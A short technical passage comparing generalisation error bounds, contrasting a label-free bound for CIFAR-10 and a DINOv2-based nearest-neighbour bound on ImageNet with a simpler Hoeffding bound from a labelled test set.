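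On ImageNet, the reported bound is 23.1 per cent and the test error is 20.9 per cent. The bound applies only to a nearest-neighbour rule that uses representations from DINOv2, an image model already trained on other data, and not to the model's own classifier.

A labelled test set still gives a tighter bound with less computation. For the network with a test error of 4.3 per cent on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 5.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The bound of 12.4 per cent requires training five extra networks and uses the same 10,000 images without their labels.
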